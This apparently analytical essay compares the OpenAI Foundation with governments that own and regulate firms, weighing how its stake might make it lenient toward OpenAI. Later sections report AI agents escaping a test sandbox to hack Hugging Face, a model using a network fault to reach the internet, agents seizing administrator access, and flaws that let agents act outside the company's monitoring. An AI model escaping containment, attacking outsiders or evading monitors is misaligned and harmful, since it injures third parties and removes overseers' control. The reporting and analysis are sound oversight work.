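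When separate government bodies own and regulate a firm, both still answer to the same superiors, who appoint the regulator's heads, approve its budget and can change the law. The OECD mentions friction when regulators take action against companies that their own government controls. Fixed terms for the regulator's heads and separate funding reduce the pressure on the regulator but do not remove it.

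Separate regulators can still be useful. The Tennessee Valley Authority owns nuclear power stations as well as coal ones, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, regulates reactors that the federal government owns. In 1985 the authority shut all five of its operating reactors because of safety problems, and the NRC did not allow them to restart until it was satisfied with the repairs. The first restarted in 1988 and the last in 2007, so the authority got no faster approval from sharing an owner with its regulator.

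Formal protections also last only as long as politicians accept them. NRC members serve five-year terms, but President Trump dismissed one member, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025, about four years before his term was due to end. An arrangement that a minister created is even easier to undo, as the division and re-merger of the Minerals Management Service showed. Mexico's regulators had constitutional protection only until one party had enough votes to amend the constitution.

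A regulator separated from the owner can also lose the inside information that an owner has about its firm. Telephone companies had a strong incentive to exaggerate their costs, so some regulators compared prices across countries. Edwards and Waverman describe how Ireland's regulator based the temporary price of leasing parts of the network on an average of prices elsewhere, and the European Commission published a benchmark drawn from the three lowest interconnection rates in the EU. Such comparisons limit how much a company can gain by exaggerating, but a country with scattered villages may really have higher costs than the benchmark allows.

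The earlier model, in which an owner-regulator halts an activity only when the harm exceeds *D + w·s·V*, shows when this loss matters most. A separate regulator that sees only a fraction *q* of the harm is still stricter than the owner if

*q > D ÷ (D + w·s·V)*

For the town's power station, that fraction was two-thirds. If the station were worth ten times as much and nothing else changed, the fraction would be a sixth. The more money the owner has at stake, the less a separate regulator needs to know to be the stricter of the two. This calculation leaves out the possibility that a firm with more to lose also hides more.

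The OECD argues that the bodies involved can still coordinate when the roles are separated. An owner could, for instance, have a duty to tell the regulator what it learns about safety. That would preserve some of the information otherwise lost through separation, provided the owner is willing to report its own firm.

### Grading the remedies

Selling the stake is the remedy with the best evidence of ending the favouritism, though that evidence is only moderate. Edwards and Waverman found that the state's share raised fees in every version of their model, and Bauer found the same in his smaller study. But ending favouritism doesn't always reduce harm. Private buyers improved some American waterworks, while England's private water companies hid illegal sewage discharges. Drinkers usually bought more after governments gave up their alcohol shops. The buyer also has to be someone other than the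 state, whereas the Indian and Russian central banks sold their shares to the state. Favouritism may be worst in the period before a sale, because the government then has a special reason to keep the share price high.

The evidence that separating the regulator from the owner reduces leniency is moderate to weak. It rests mainly on the telephone study, which measured favouritism directly but covered only one industry in 15 fairly similar countries. The case histories are mixed. The NRC kept some of the AEC's habits, English rivers improved after 1989 for several reasons besides the new regulator, and Norway succeeded with separate bodies partly because its civil service was already good. The telephone study does give a clear reason to prefer detailed protections for the regulator, such as fixed terms and secure funding, to formal separation alone.

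There is only weak evidence that adding an outside regulator ends the leniency when the owner keeps its own powers. Competition authorities act as outside regulators when they bring cases against state companies that already have their own regulator, and they sometimes win. The OECD staff's 2018 note describes how Ukraine's authority fined a state airport in 2017 for shutting out a competitor, and the country's Supreme Court upheld the decision the next year. South Africa's authority took much longer to penalize Telkom, the national telephone company. Internet providers complained in 2002, Telkom argued in court that only the telecoms regulator could hear the case, and the penalty came in 2012. These cases show that outside regulators can act against state firms, but not that they do so as often as against private ones. American state and federal agencies fined public power plants and hospitals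 less often than private ones, even though they were outsiders to most of those that local governments owned.

There is almost no direct evidence on whether publishing a regulator's decisions makes it less lenient, because the telephone study did not measure this and the legal cases do not isolate it. Leniency is hard to measure mainly because researchers don't know which violations a regulator saw and chose to overlook. If the regulator published those choices, researchers could count them. Publication takes few resources and does not prevent any of the other remedies, so it may be worth doing even without proof that it changes behaviour. It would work badly where the reasons for a decision contain trade secrets or details of a security flaw, which the regulator would have to withhold or release late.

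## How far does a foundation with AI-lab shares resemble a state owner?

Like a state that owns a power company, the OpenAI Foundation holds shares in a firm and can also order that firm to stop doing something dangerous. Unlike a state, it does not collect taxes, face elections or run essential services. Some of these differences should make it more lenient than a state, and others less lenient.

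So far the comparison fits only this one foundation. Anthropic plans to set aside 5% of its shares for a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Those shares would be worth about $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation of Anthropic's stock market debut. Unless the fund also gets a say in which models Anthropic releases, it will be an ordinary donor with a large holding in one company.

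### One fortune and one board

*OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026) describes a July 2026 Financial Times report that OpenAI had proposed giving the US government a 5% stake, then worth about $42.6 billion. The federal government raises more than $5 trillion a year, so if OpenAI's shares became worthless, it would lose about three days' revenue, while the OpenAI Foundation would lose nearly everything it owns. In this respect the foundation is more like a government that depends on oil revenue than like the US government.

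A large fortune in one company tempts the people in charge only if they care about it. The Foundation's directors don't get richer when it does, because directors of a charity can't take a share of its earnings, as Gioino points out. But they do decide how to spend the money, and every rise in the share price lets them promise more. *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (Observer, 2026) reported that they had hired people to run the grant programmes by March 2026. These staff and their grantees are in much the same position as teachers in a town where the power station pays for the schools. There are still few of them, and the Foundation's pledge to give $25 billion has no time frame, according to *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (WTOP News, 2026). The pressure should grow as more organizations come to rely on the grants.

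Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, which gives them inside knowledge that an outside regulator lacks. But most of the people who can stop a release may already have approved the business plan that depends on it. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the two bodies were tied together at the hips and the ankles. She contrasted them with California's nonprofit health insurers in the 1990s, which could become for-profit companies only after their charitable assets were safe. Those deals created independent foundations, such as the California Endowment, with boards separate from the companies the money came from.

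Voters can remove a council that tolerates smoke, but they can't remove the Foundation's directors. The council also has to deal with sick residents and falling house prices, whereas the Foundation doesn't pay for hospitals or clean-ups. Its most likely critics are other charities, many of which might want its money. A grant doesn't always prevent criticism, though. PICO California, a network of community groups, accepted $450,000 from the Foundation and still intends to campaign within the Eyes on OpenAI coalition. Elections can also encourage leniency, because voters want cheap electricity as well as clean air. The lack of voters therefore does more to make the Foundation hard to correct than to give it a reason for favouritism.

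OpenAI's need for cash probably matters more. The company was on course to burn $45 billion in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), so it has to keep selling new shares to investors. A government can cover its firm's losses while a plant is shut, but the Foundation can't cover OpenAI's, because its wealth is in OpenAI shares. A long halt that frightened investors could therefore cost far more than the sales lost during it.

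OpenAI also has strong rivals, unlike a town waterworks or the Swedish alcohol monopoly. It would lose customers to them during a halt, which raises *V*, the value that the halt destroys, and gives an owner a selfish reason for leniency. But a rival may also release something just as dangerous, which lowers the harm that a halt prevents. An independent regulator with power over only one lab would have to consider that too.

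### Duties and powers that many states lack

The Foundation has a charitable duty to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. On paper this resembles the mandate of Sweden's alcohol shops, while most national oil companies have no similar mandate. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, noticed that OpenAI's tax filing for 2024 had dropped the word "safely" from its mission. He told Gioino that it would be hard to hold either board accountable for safety when neither mission includes it. OpenAI replied that the new wording served the same goal.

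Ebrahim's worry seems overstated for decisions about safety, because the agreement with the attorneys general requires the company's directors and the Foundation's safety committee to consider only the mission when making them. The worry is more justified for other decisions. The critics at Not For Private Gain regretted in their *November Update* that the rule does not explicitly cover decisions such as lobbying. The company's directors could therefore weigh shareholders' interests when they decide whether to oppose a new safety law. Ebrahim explains in Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties* that the board of a public benefit corporation decides how to balance the interests it must consider, which gives the directors wide discretion outside safety.

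The mission also gives directors a way to consider the Foundation's finances in safety decisions. The agreement bars them from considering stockholders' financial interests on safety matters, which, read literally, excludes the Foundation's own losses because it is a stockholder. But a director could sincerely reason that a lower share price would harm humanity by reducing grants for curing disease. Swedish officials have less room for this argument because the alcohol shops exist to reduce drinking, not to raise money for good causes.

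The Foundation has a clearer advantage in outside supervision. When a national government favours its own firm, often only a court can object. Two state attorneys general supervise the Foundation, and neither controls it or owns its shares. Their independence isn't perfect, because OpenAI has its headquarters in California, which collects income tax from many of its staff, but that interest is small compared with the Foundation's.

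Unlike a government that owns mines or power plants, the Foundation doesn't have to protect jobs in a mining town or maintain the electricity supply. If it delays a new model, people can keep using the old ones, so *D*, the harm that a halt does to the public, may be small. It does have something like a constituency in OpenAI's employees, who own shares and can easily find work at rival labs. When the nonprofit's board fired Altman in 2023, more than 700 of the roughly 770 staff threatened to leave, and the board gave way. A government that closes a mine also faces angry workers, but they can't usually take the mine's business to a competitor.

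The foundation's Safety and Security Committee has one task, whereas the Minerals Management Service had to both speed up offshore drilling and make it safe. The committee is also better placed than the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff were, because its members are directors. However, they share a board with the people who plan the foundation's grants.

The committee can also order a halt, so it doesn't depend on fines. And OpenAI can't ask a legislature for an exemption, as the Tennessee Valley Authority did for its dam. These two differences remove one of the main causes of leniency in Konisky and Teodoro's theory, the fear that somebody will overturn the penalty. But a halt costs a part-owner more than any other measure.

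### What a delay would cost the Foundation

Suppose the committee delays an important model and OpenAI's value falls by 5%. This would be a serious delay. If investors want a return of 15% a year, delaying all the company's future profits by four months would lower its value by nearly 5%. Delaying one model would normally postpone only some of the profits, though the loss could be larger if customers left.

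In March 2026, OpenAI raised money at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Verdict's *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation* (2026). A 5% fall in that valuation would cost the holder of a 26% stake about $11 billion. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reported that the valuation rose to $1.25 trillion in November. OpenAI had not confirmed this figure in writing when The Rio Times' *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (2026) went to press. At the new valuation, the same 5% fall would cost the Foundation $16.3 billion if it still held 26%.

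It probably holds less, because OpenAI has issued new shares since the recapitalization. The March round sold up to $122 billion of shares, or 14.3% of the company, and the November round could sell another $20 billion, or 1.6%. If the Foundation bought none of them, its share would be

*26% × (1 − 0.143) × (1 − 0.016) ≈ 22%*

and its loss would be $13.8 billion. The true share could be higher, because part of Amazon's money from the March round depends on later conditions and the Foundation has rights to more shares. It could also be lower if OpenAI has issued many shares to its staff.

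In the halting model, a stake raises the harm an owner-regulator tolerates by *w·s·V*, where *s·V* is the Foundation's loss and *w* is the weight it gives that loss compared with harm to the public. The table shows this extra harm in billions of dollars.

| Weight *w* | March 2026, 26% stake | November 2026, 22% stake | November 2026, 26% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
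| 0.25 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 11.1 | 13.8 | 16.3 |

Suppose a disaster would do $1 trillion of damage, and delaying the model would cost the public $1 billion in lost benefits. An independent regulator would order the delay if that removed more than a 0.1% chance of the disaster. With a weight of 0.25 and the November valuation, the Foundation would order it only if the chance was above a threshold between 0.44% and 0.51%. The Foundation would tolerate more than four times as much risk as the regulator, even though it valued a dollar of its own only a quarter as much as a dollar of the public's.

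Nobody outside the Foundation knows how much weight it gives to money. The attorneys general's rule implies that the weight should be zero on safety matters, but the directors vote in private and may not know themselves how much the money sways them. Comparing the loss with the Foundation's grants does little to settle the question. A loss of $14 billion to $16 billion is more than 300 times what the nonprofit gave in 2025 and more than half of the $25 billion pledge. The Foundation planned to give at least $1 billion in 2026, and at that rate the loss equals 14 to 16 years of grants. A director who thinks about everything the Foundation could ever give away would see this as a very large loss.

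A director thinking about next year's budget might hardly notice a fall in the share price. At $1 billion a year, the Foundation is spending about a third of 1% of a stake worth $275 billion to $325 billion, so it could absorb the loss without cancelling any grants. The low payout that annoys other charities may therefore make its safety decisions slightly easier for now. If the Foundation had to follow the 5% rule that binds most large foundations, a fall in the share price would soon mean smaller grants, though its stake would also shrink as it sold shares.

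Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told WTOP News that people tend to focus on the financial side, but that whether OpenAI's product serves humanity matters just as much. If the directors agree with him, the weight they give to financial returns could be close to zero.

### What a disaster would cost it

OpenAI currently pays its shareholders nothing. Its high valuation depends on profits that investors expect years from now, and a catastrophe that ended the business would wipe out all those profits. A state that has collected dividends from a power station for thirty years keeps those dividends even if the station explodes. Almost all of the OpenAI Foundation's return on its shares is still to come, so it has more to lose from a disaster and might be more careful than a state.

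This protection is weaker than it looks, even when the company would bear the whole disaster. Suppose that releasing a model now might destroy OpenAI, and that a delay costing 5% of the company's value would remove the danger. An owner who cared only about money would delay if the chance of ruin were above 5%. At a 2% chance, the owner would release the model, because releasing it would lose 2% of the company's value on average and delaying it would lose 5%. The size of the stake makes no difference, because it scales both losses equally. The stake therefore restrains its owner only when the danger is very high or a delay is cheap. Most people would think a 2% chance of a disaster that large was unacceptable.

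Many harms from AI would fall mainly on people other than a lab's shareholders. Several lawsuits against OpenAI allege wrongful death and psychological manipulation, but they cost the company money only if the courts agree or customers leave. Investors raised their valuation of the company despite the lawsuits. If somebody used a model to help plan a biological attack, investigators might never prove where the help came from. The share price would also not reflect slow harms, just as tobacco companies' share prices did not reflect deaths from smoking.

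Even a company that had to pay for all the harm it caused could lose no more than it is worth. American agencies value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when they weigh safety rules. By that measure, a disaster that killed 100,000 people would do $1.3 trillion of harm, slightly more than OpenAI's whole valuation and at least four times the value of the Foundation's stake. A disaster that killed a million would do ten times as much harm without increasing the Foundation's loss. Once the harm exceeds OpenAI's value, only the Foundation's mission, not its financial interest, gives it a reason for more caution. A government also cares too little about some disasters, but it would have to treat the injured, support the bereaved and face the survivors at the next election.

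### Arguments about public stakes in AI labs

Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison between the OpenAI Foundation and states that regulate firms they own. But the proposal to give the US government a stake in AI labs started a debate in 2026 about whether a government could regulate labs it partly owned, and several of the arguments apply to the Foundation.

Most of the critics expected leniency. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) noted that the government would have a vested interest when it decided whether to limit a model's release. Michael Bloomberg argued that a stake would turn the government from a regulator into an investor seeking profit, leading to cronyism, according to ChinaTechNews' *Billionaire Mike Bloomberg warns Trump's AI ownership plan* (2026). The Indian Express' *The Indian government should not invest in AI companies*,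 an opinion article about a similar plan in India, warned that every later decision by the ministry concerned would affect the value of its own shares, intentionally or not. These arguments apply at least as strongly to the Foundation, whose share of OpenAI is four or five times as large as the one offered to Washington.

Other objections apply less well to the Foundation. American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* predicted that firms with a government shareholder would push for rules that keep out competitors. The Foundation makes no rules for other labs, so it can't keep them out this way. *The Socialist Temptation of Sam Altman*, a Hindustan Times editorial, warns that the government would keep a failing OpenAI alive to avoid a loss on its stake. The Foundation might want to do the same, but it has no cash for a rescue.

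*The Shareholder's Brake*, from the anonymous newsletter Scenarica (2026), gives the most detailed version of the argument. In its example, a six-month hold on a model lowers a lab's value by 10%, and a 5% public stake in the lab, which is worth $852 billion, loses "more than two billion dollars". That estimate is too cautious, because the stake would be worth $42.6 billion and a tenth of that is about $4.3 billion. In this scenario, nobody is corrupt. The fund's manager would do the job properly by pointing out the cost at each meeting, and over many decisions the safety officials would need stronger and stronger evidence to win.

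Scenarica also rejects the usual precedents of state-owned banks, carmakers and oil fields. In those cases, it argues, the regulator and the shareholder both want a healthy firm, so they never have to disagree. With AI, safety sometimes requires the state to destroy value on purpose by holding back a model. If this were right, we could learn little about the OpenAI Foundation from the record of state owners, and that record might make the foundation look safer than it is.

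The newsletter overstates this contrast. Somebody does have to decide whether oil is safe to pump, as the Deepwater Horizon disaster showed. Alaska, whose oil fund the newsletter cites as free of this conflict, had the Exxon Valdez spill. Safety can also reduce state revenue from coal mining and tobacco. The newsletter's argument is stronger for banks, where a careful supervisor and a long-term shareholder want much the same thing.

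Supporters of public stakes mostly agree that the conflict exists but think careful design can contain it. Morin (2026), in *Issue #23*, argues that competition law, privacy law and safety rules govern what companies do but never who owns them, so they can't share out the gains. His models are the funds of Norway and Alaska. Norway's fund holds small stakes in foreign companies that Norway doesn't regulate, so it is a good model for sharing wealth but not for a body that also has to stop dangerous releases. In Singapore, the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett went further and argued for nationalizing parts of the industry. Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, reported their argument but disagreed, preferring the state as a referee.

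Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that a small public stake could make AI companies more legitimate and let citizens share the gains, but that a state that owned part of a lab might investigate it less aggressively. His solution is a public fund with limited or no voting rights, kept separate from any ministry that regulates or buys AI.

People who write about the Foundation rarely mention state owners. Some compare it with the Novo Nordisk Foundation, the Danish charity that controls the maker of Ozempic, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported. Critics reply that the Danish foundation has a fully independent board and predictable yearly grants. The comparison is useful for understanding ownership but less useful for judging leniency, because government agencies, not the foundation, decide whether the company's drugs are safe enough to sell.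 Bracy, one of the critics who warned OpenAI's investors about the restructuring, told Vox Media that the Foundation is "never going to make a decision that is bad for the company". Kolter testified that his committee twice asked for a model to be delayed, which makes "never" hard to defend unless the delays also served the company by preventing an embarrassing failure. Taylor's defence is that a more successful company means more money for philanthropy. That explains where the grants will come from, but not why the oversight would stay strict.

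The Foundation breaks nearly all of Kalash's rules, since its special shares carry control and its safety committee belongs to the body that holds the stake. But his rules would affect a charity differently. A government that gave up its votes in a lab could still regulate the lab through laws, agencies and courts. The Foundation has only the powers that come with its special shares and its agreement with OpenAI. If it became a passive investor, it would have no conflict of interest because it would no longer oversee anything.

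## What does the comparison predict, and what does the record so far show?

Officials rarely admit that they go easy on a firm they own, so outsiders have to look for patterns in what the officials do. The record of state owners suggests five such patterns to check for at the OpenAI Foundation. Most of the evidence comes from July to November 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked another company, OpenAI twice paused training, and California sued.

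| Prediction about the Foundation | Basis in the state cases | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| It knows about problems but rarely orders a formal halt | American regulators fined public power plants less often than private ones | The committee stops a release that the company wants |
| It is most lenient where it has discretion and publishes no reasons | Competition authorities closed cases against state firms in return for promises | Unpublished decisions that later come out prove as strict as published ones |
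| It grows more lenient before a share sale or listing | Governments preparing a sale have a reason to keep the share price high | It imposes a costly halt shortly before a listing |
| Outside bodies impose the hard penalties | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept the Tennessee Valley Authority's reactors shut | It blocks a release or removes directors before any outside body acts |
| It grows stricter when outsiders can see the evidence | Swedish alcohol shops, whose harms researchers measure closely, are strict | It delays a model when no public incident has forced it to |

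Some of these predictions are weak tests. Courts fine private firms too, and almost any company becomes more careful after a public scandal. A pattern is evidence of an owner's leniency only if it is stronger at OpenAI than at labs without such an owner.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The nonprofit took its harshest step so far under the earlier structure, before it had its present stake. In November 2023 its board dismissed Sam Altman, alleging that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. It reinstated him five days later, and several directors who had opposed him left, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI's for-profit transition* (2025).

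No outside body had demanded Altman's dismissal, so it counts against the idea that this owner never acts first. But the directors accused him of a lack of candour, not of releasing a dangerous model, so the case doesn't show how they would have treated a safety breach. They may also have known too little to judge one. Public Citizen's *California's Attorney General Must Investigate OpenAI's Non-Profit Status and Valuation* claimed that the board had not known about a ChatGPT release and other key details before the dismissal.

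Investors reportedly balked at nonprofit control after this, and OpenAI made plans to remove it. According to Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, the company's lawyers wrote in May 2025 that many potential investors had declined to invest because of OpenAI's unusual governance. The lawyers had a reason to stress this problem, since they were arguing for the restructuring. Obsolete also noted that Bloomberg had described one recent funding round as oversubscribed.

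The present directors know what happened to their predecessors. A drastic step might fail, frighten investors and put the nonprofit's powers at risk again. In Konisky and Teodoro's theory, the regulator holds back because a court may overturn the penalty. A director could hold back for much the same reason, even without caring about the value of the shares.

### An attack that the overseer did not see coming

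In July 2026 OpenAI was testing experimental models in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from the internet. Agents running on the models got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents allegedly took part over roughly two and a half days. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw.

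An owner's main advantage over an outside regulator is that it can see inside the firm, so the comparison predicts that an owner will know about problems. That prediction did badly here. OpenAI says it realized that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face, the victim, told it days later. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, alleges that the company had ignored or missed signs of escaping agents for weeks. If the managers didn't know, their overseers could hardly have known either.

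From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. The researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They also found a way for OpenAI's coding agents to act with all of their users' permissions. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but neither nonprofit has verified this.

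The attack also happened during testing, when the Foundation's oversight may be weak. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described the Safety and Security Committee as overseeing major model releases. The committee's powers under the agreement with the attorneys general cover safety and security in general, so they should formally extend to testing. But a committee that mainly reviews finished models before launch would not catch a model that does damage during testing.

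### Who stopped the training

OpenAI's response looks strict. In August it stopped reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Early evidence that its coming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety rules gave OpenAI a second reason to stop. It moved its research to more isolated systems and expanded its monitoring, which added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitored.

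On 20 September an OpenAI model in training exploited a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese account of the company's disclosure. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to the flagship model it had just begun to release. The new model was more persistent at finishing tasks, but the company was not satisfied with how it balanced this with avoiding unauthorized behaviour.

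| Action | Who took or explained it | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal of Altman, November 2023 | The nonprofit's board | A dispute about his candour |
| Two requests to delay a model, by May 2026 | The Safety and Security Committee, according to its chair's testimony | Not public |
| Two-week pause, August 2026 | The company's vice president for research and safety, and its chief scientist | The Hugging Face attack and early evidence about Astra |
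| 11-day pause, September 2026 | The company | A model's escape onto the internet |
| Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The company's head of safety systems | Public reports of agents entering government websites |

Company managers explained the decisions made after the attack. Amelia Glaese, the vice president, said researchers could not continue affected work until the new requirements were met, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Scripps News' *OpenAI's new AI tool was too capable. Now its release is delayed*.

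The committee may have had a part in the pauses, but OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), an account of the company's safety process published in November, leaves this unclear. OpenAI wrote that its safety determinations "may be reviewed" with an internal advisory group and "overseen by" the committee. The committee could have demanded the pauses, approved them or heard about them afterwards, and the company does not seem to have said which. Managers who expect a veto may also stop before they receive one, so the lack of a public order from the committee is only weak evidence of leniency.

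The pauses are also weak evidence of strictness. Even a company with no safety committee would have had good reasons to stop after its agents attacked another firm, such as lawsuits, worried customers and the risk of a second attack. The timing also suggests political pressure. Scripps News noted that OpenAI confirmed the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra a day before technology executives met President Trump. But The Wall Street Journal had already reported the delay, so OpenAI may have decided on it earlier.

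A made-up calculation shows how little the pauses can settle. Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that the Foundation is strict or lenient. If it is strict, pauses after such an attack are 90% likely. If it is lenient they might still be 75% likely, because the managers have reasons of their own. Seeing the pauses then raises the chance that the Foundation is strict from 50% to

*0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.75) ≈ 55%*

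A delay that no scandal had forced would be stronger evidence that the Foundation is strict. If a strict Foundation had a 40% chance of ordering one and a lenient Foundation had a 10% chance, seeing one would raise the probability that the Foundation is strict from the same 50% to 80%. The two delays that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, described in court may be examples. They came before the Hugging Face attack, and no known public incident explains them. But outsiders can't check how much the requests burdened the company or whether its managers objected.

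The pauses cost OpenAI something. If the 25 days of stopped training had delayed all of its future profits by 25 days, and investors wanted a return of 15% a year, the company would have lost about 1% of its value. That is about $8 billion at the March valuation, and the Foundation's share would be about $2 billion. The true cost was probably much lower, since the company kept selling its existing models throughout.

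### Decisions without published reasons

A dispute from February 2026 shows why discretion is hard to police. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI broke its own safety framework by releasing a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. California's AI safety law, SB 53, requires large developers to follow the safety plans they publish, so breaking the framework could also break the law. OpenAI disputes the claim. Fortune (2026) reported the group's argument that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, complained that the law already let companies choose their own plan.

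A strict overseer and a lenient one could both accept the company's reading of an unclear rule, though for different reasons. The committee could have published its view of the dispute without revealing technical secrets, but it does not seem to have done so. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it would rewrite the framework with stricter safeguards. That should leave less room for lenient readings, although the company still writes the rules by which it judges itself.

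This prediction fits the record, but it is nearly impossible to refute while the decisions remain secret. The best evidence would come from a lawsuit forcing OpenAI to release the committee's minutes. Kolter's testimony also emerged through a lawsuit, and it made the committee look stricter than its critics had assumed.

### Strictness before a listing

OpenAI hopes to be ready to list its shares in 2027, so the autumn of 2026 may be an early test of whether leniency grows as a share sale approaches. GPT-6.1 Astra was held back only weeks before OpenAI raised money at a much higher valuation, which counts against that prediction. Investors had other reasons to pay more, but they evidently did not regard two pauses and a shelved model as ruinous.

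This complicates the model of an owner-regulator, which assumes that halting an activity always lowers the firm's value. After a scandal, a pause may protect that value by reassuring investors and customers, in which case even an owner who cared only about money would order it. The harder test is whether the owner would order a halt that investors would dislike, such as withdrawing a profitable AI model just before the company publishes its accounts for a listing.

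Other events that autumn fit the prediction better. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers and gave outside assessors less access than Altman had promised. As far as the public knows, the Foundation made neither decision, and both have other explanations. Even so, critics see the listing as a reason for more supervision. According to the Economic Security Project, a coalition that includes Economic Security California asked Bonta to examine whether the Foundation's governance protects it against conflicts of interest. The coalition also wanted an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sells shares to the public.

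### California sues the owner as well as the company

Bonta had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack by early September, according to a POLITICO story that Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) relayed. On 16 November he sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. He alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about how safely it tested its models, and that its testing created a public nuisance, a danger to a whole community that outweighed any social value.

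In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while it trains and tests experimental models, and that it failed to follow its own policies for containing them. He calls the attack foreseeable and blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety. He lists other incidents, including attacks on foreign government databases and one in which OpenAI's own agents gained administrator access to its critical systems. He also says the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though not all of these incidents were attacks on outsiders.

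Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He says it answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If this is accurate, it matters for the Foundation too, because its committee depends on the same company for information. But the committee has a right to information that the attorney general lacks, so it may have received much more.

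The lawsuit contains less information about the Foundation's own conduct than one might expect from its being a defendant. In the introduction to the complaint, Bonta refers to the Foundation and the company together as "OpenAI" and accuses them jointly of testing without proper oversight. He does not identify anything there that the directors or the Safety and Security Committee in particular did or failed to do. Naming the Foundation is also not unusual, since the Florida Attorney General made it a defendant in the state's June suit over ChatGPT's effects on users. A lawyer may name a parent organization mainly so that a court order binds it as well.

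Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reported that California wants the court to make OpenAI change how it works, including by adding monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from unlawful conduct and to pay a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted only 80 violations, the Foundation would pay at most $200,000, which is trivial for an organization with more than $200 billion. If the court instead counted every customer who saw a misleading statement as a separate violation, a million such customers would raise the maximum to $2.5 billion for each defendant.

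OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports on the attack, had strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on the allegations.

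The lawsuit supports the prediction that outside bodies impose the hard penalties, though California has so far only asked for them. It is also a small test of whether a financial interest stops a government from acting. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI firms drew so much investment to California in 2026 that they helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. About half of the investment in the industry was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bonta sued anyway, perhaps because he doesn't manage the state's budget. He also had a personal reason not to sue, since he had approved OpenAI's restructuring a year before and a scandal there could have embarrassed him.

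### The researchers' letter

At the end of September OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. On 8 October they published a letter addressed to OpenAI's board members, the Safety and Security Committee and two advisory bodies.

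The dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to preserve people's ability to monitor what its models are doing, protect open discussion between its researchers and outside experts, and keep its promise to admit outside assessors. They warned that their dismissal was making former colleagues afraid to speak. Korbak, who had been the main technical contact for METR, said managers had told him orally, without giving details, that he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR. He wrote that talking to METR was his job, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

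OpenAI said an investigation found that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The company also said the breach went beyond what the letter described, but would not discuss the details. It said it agreed with the letter on monitoring and outside assessors. The researchers deny leaking anything, and no public evidence settles who is right.

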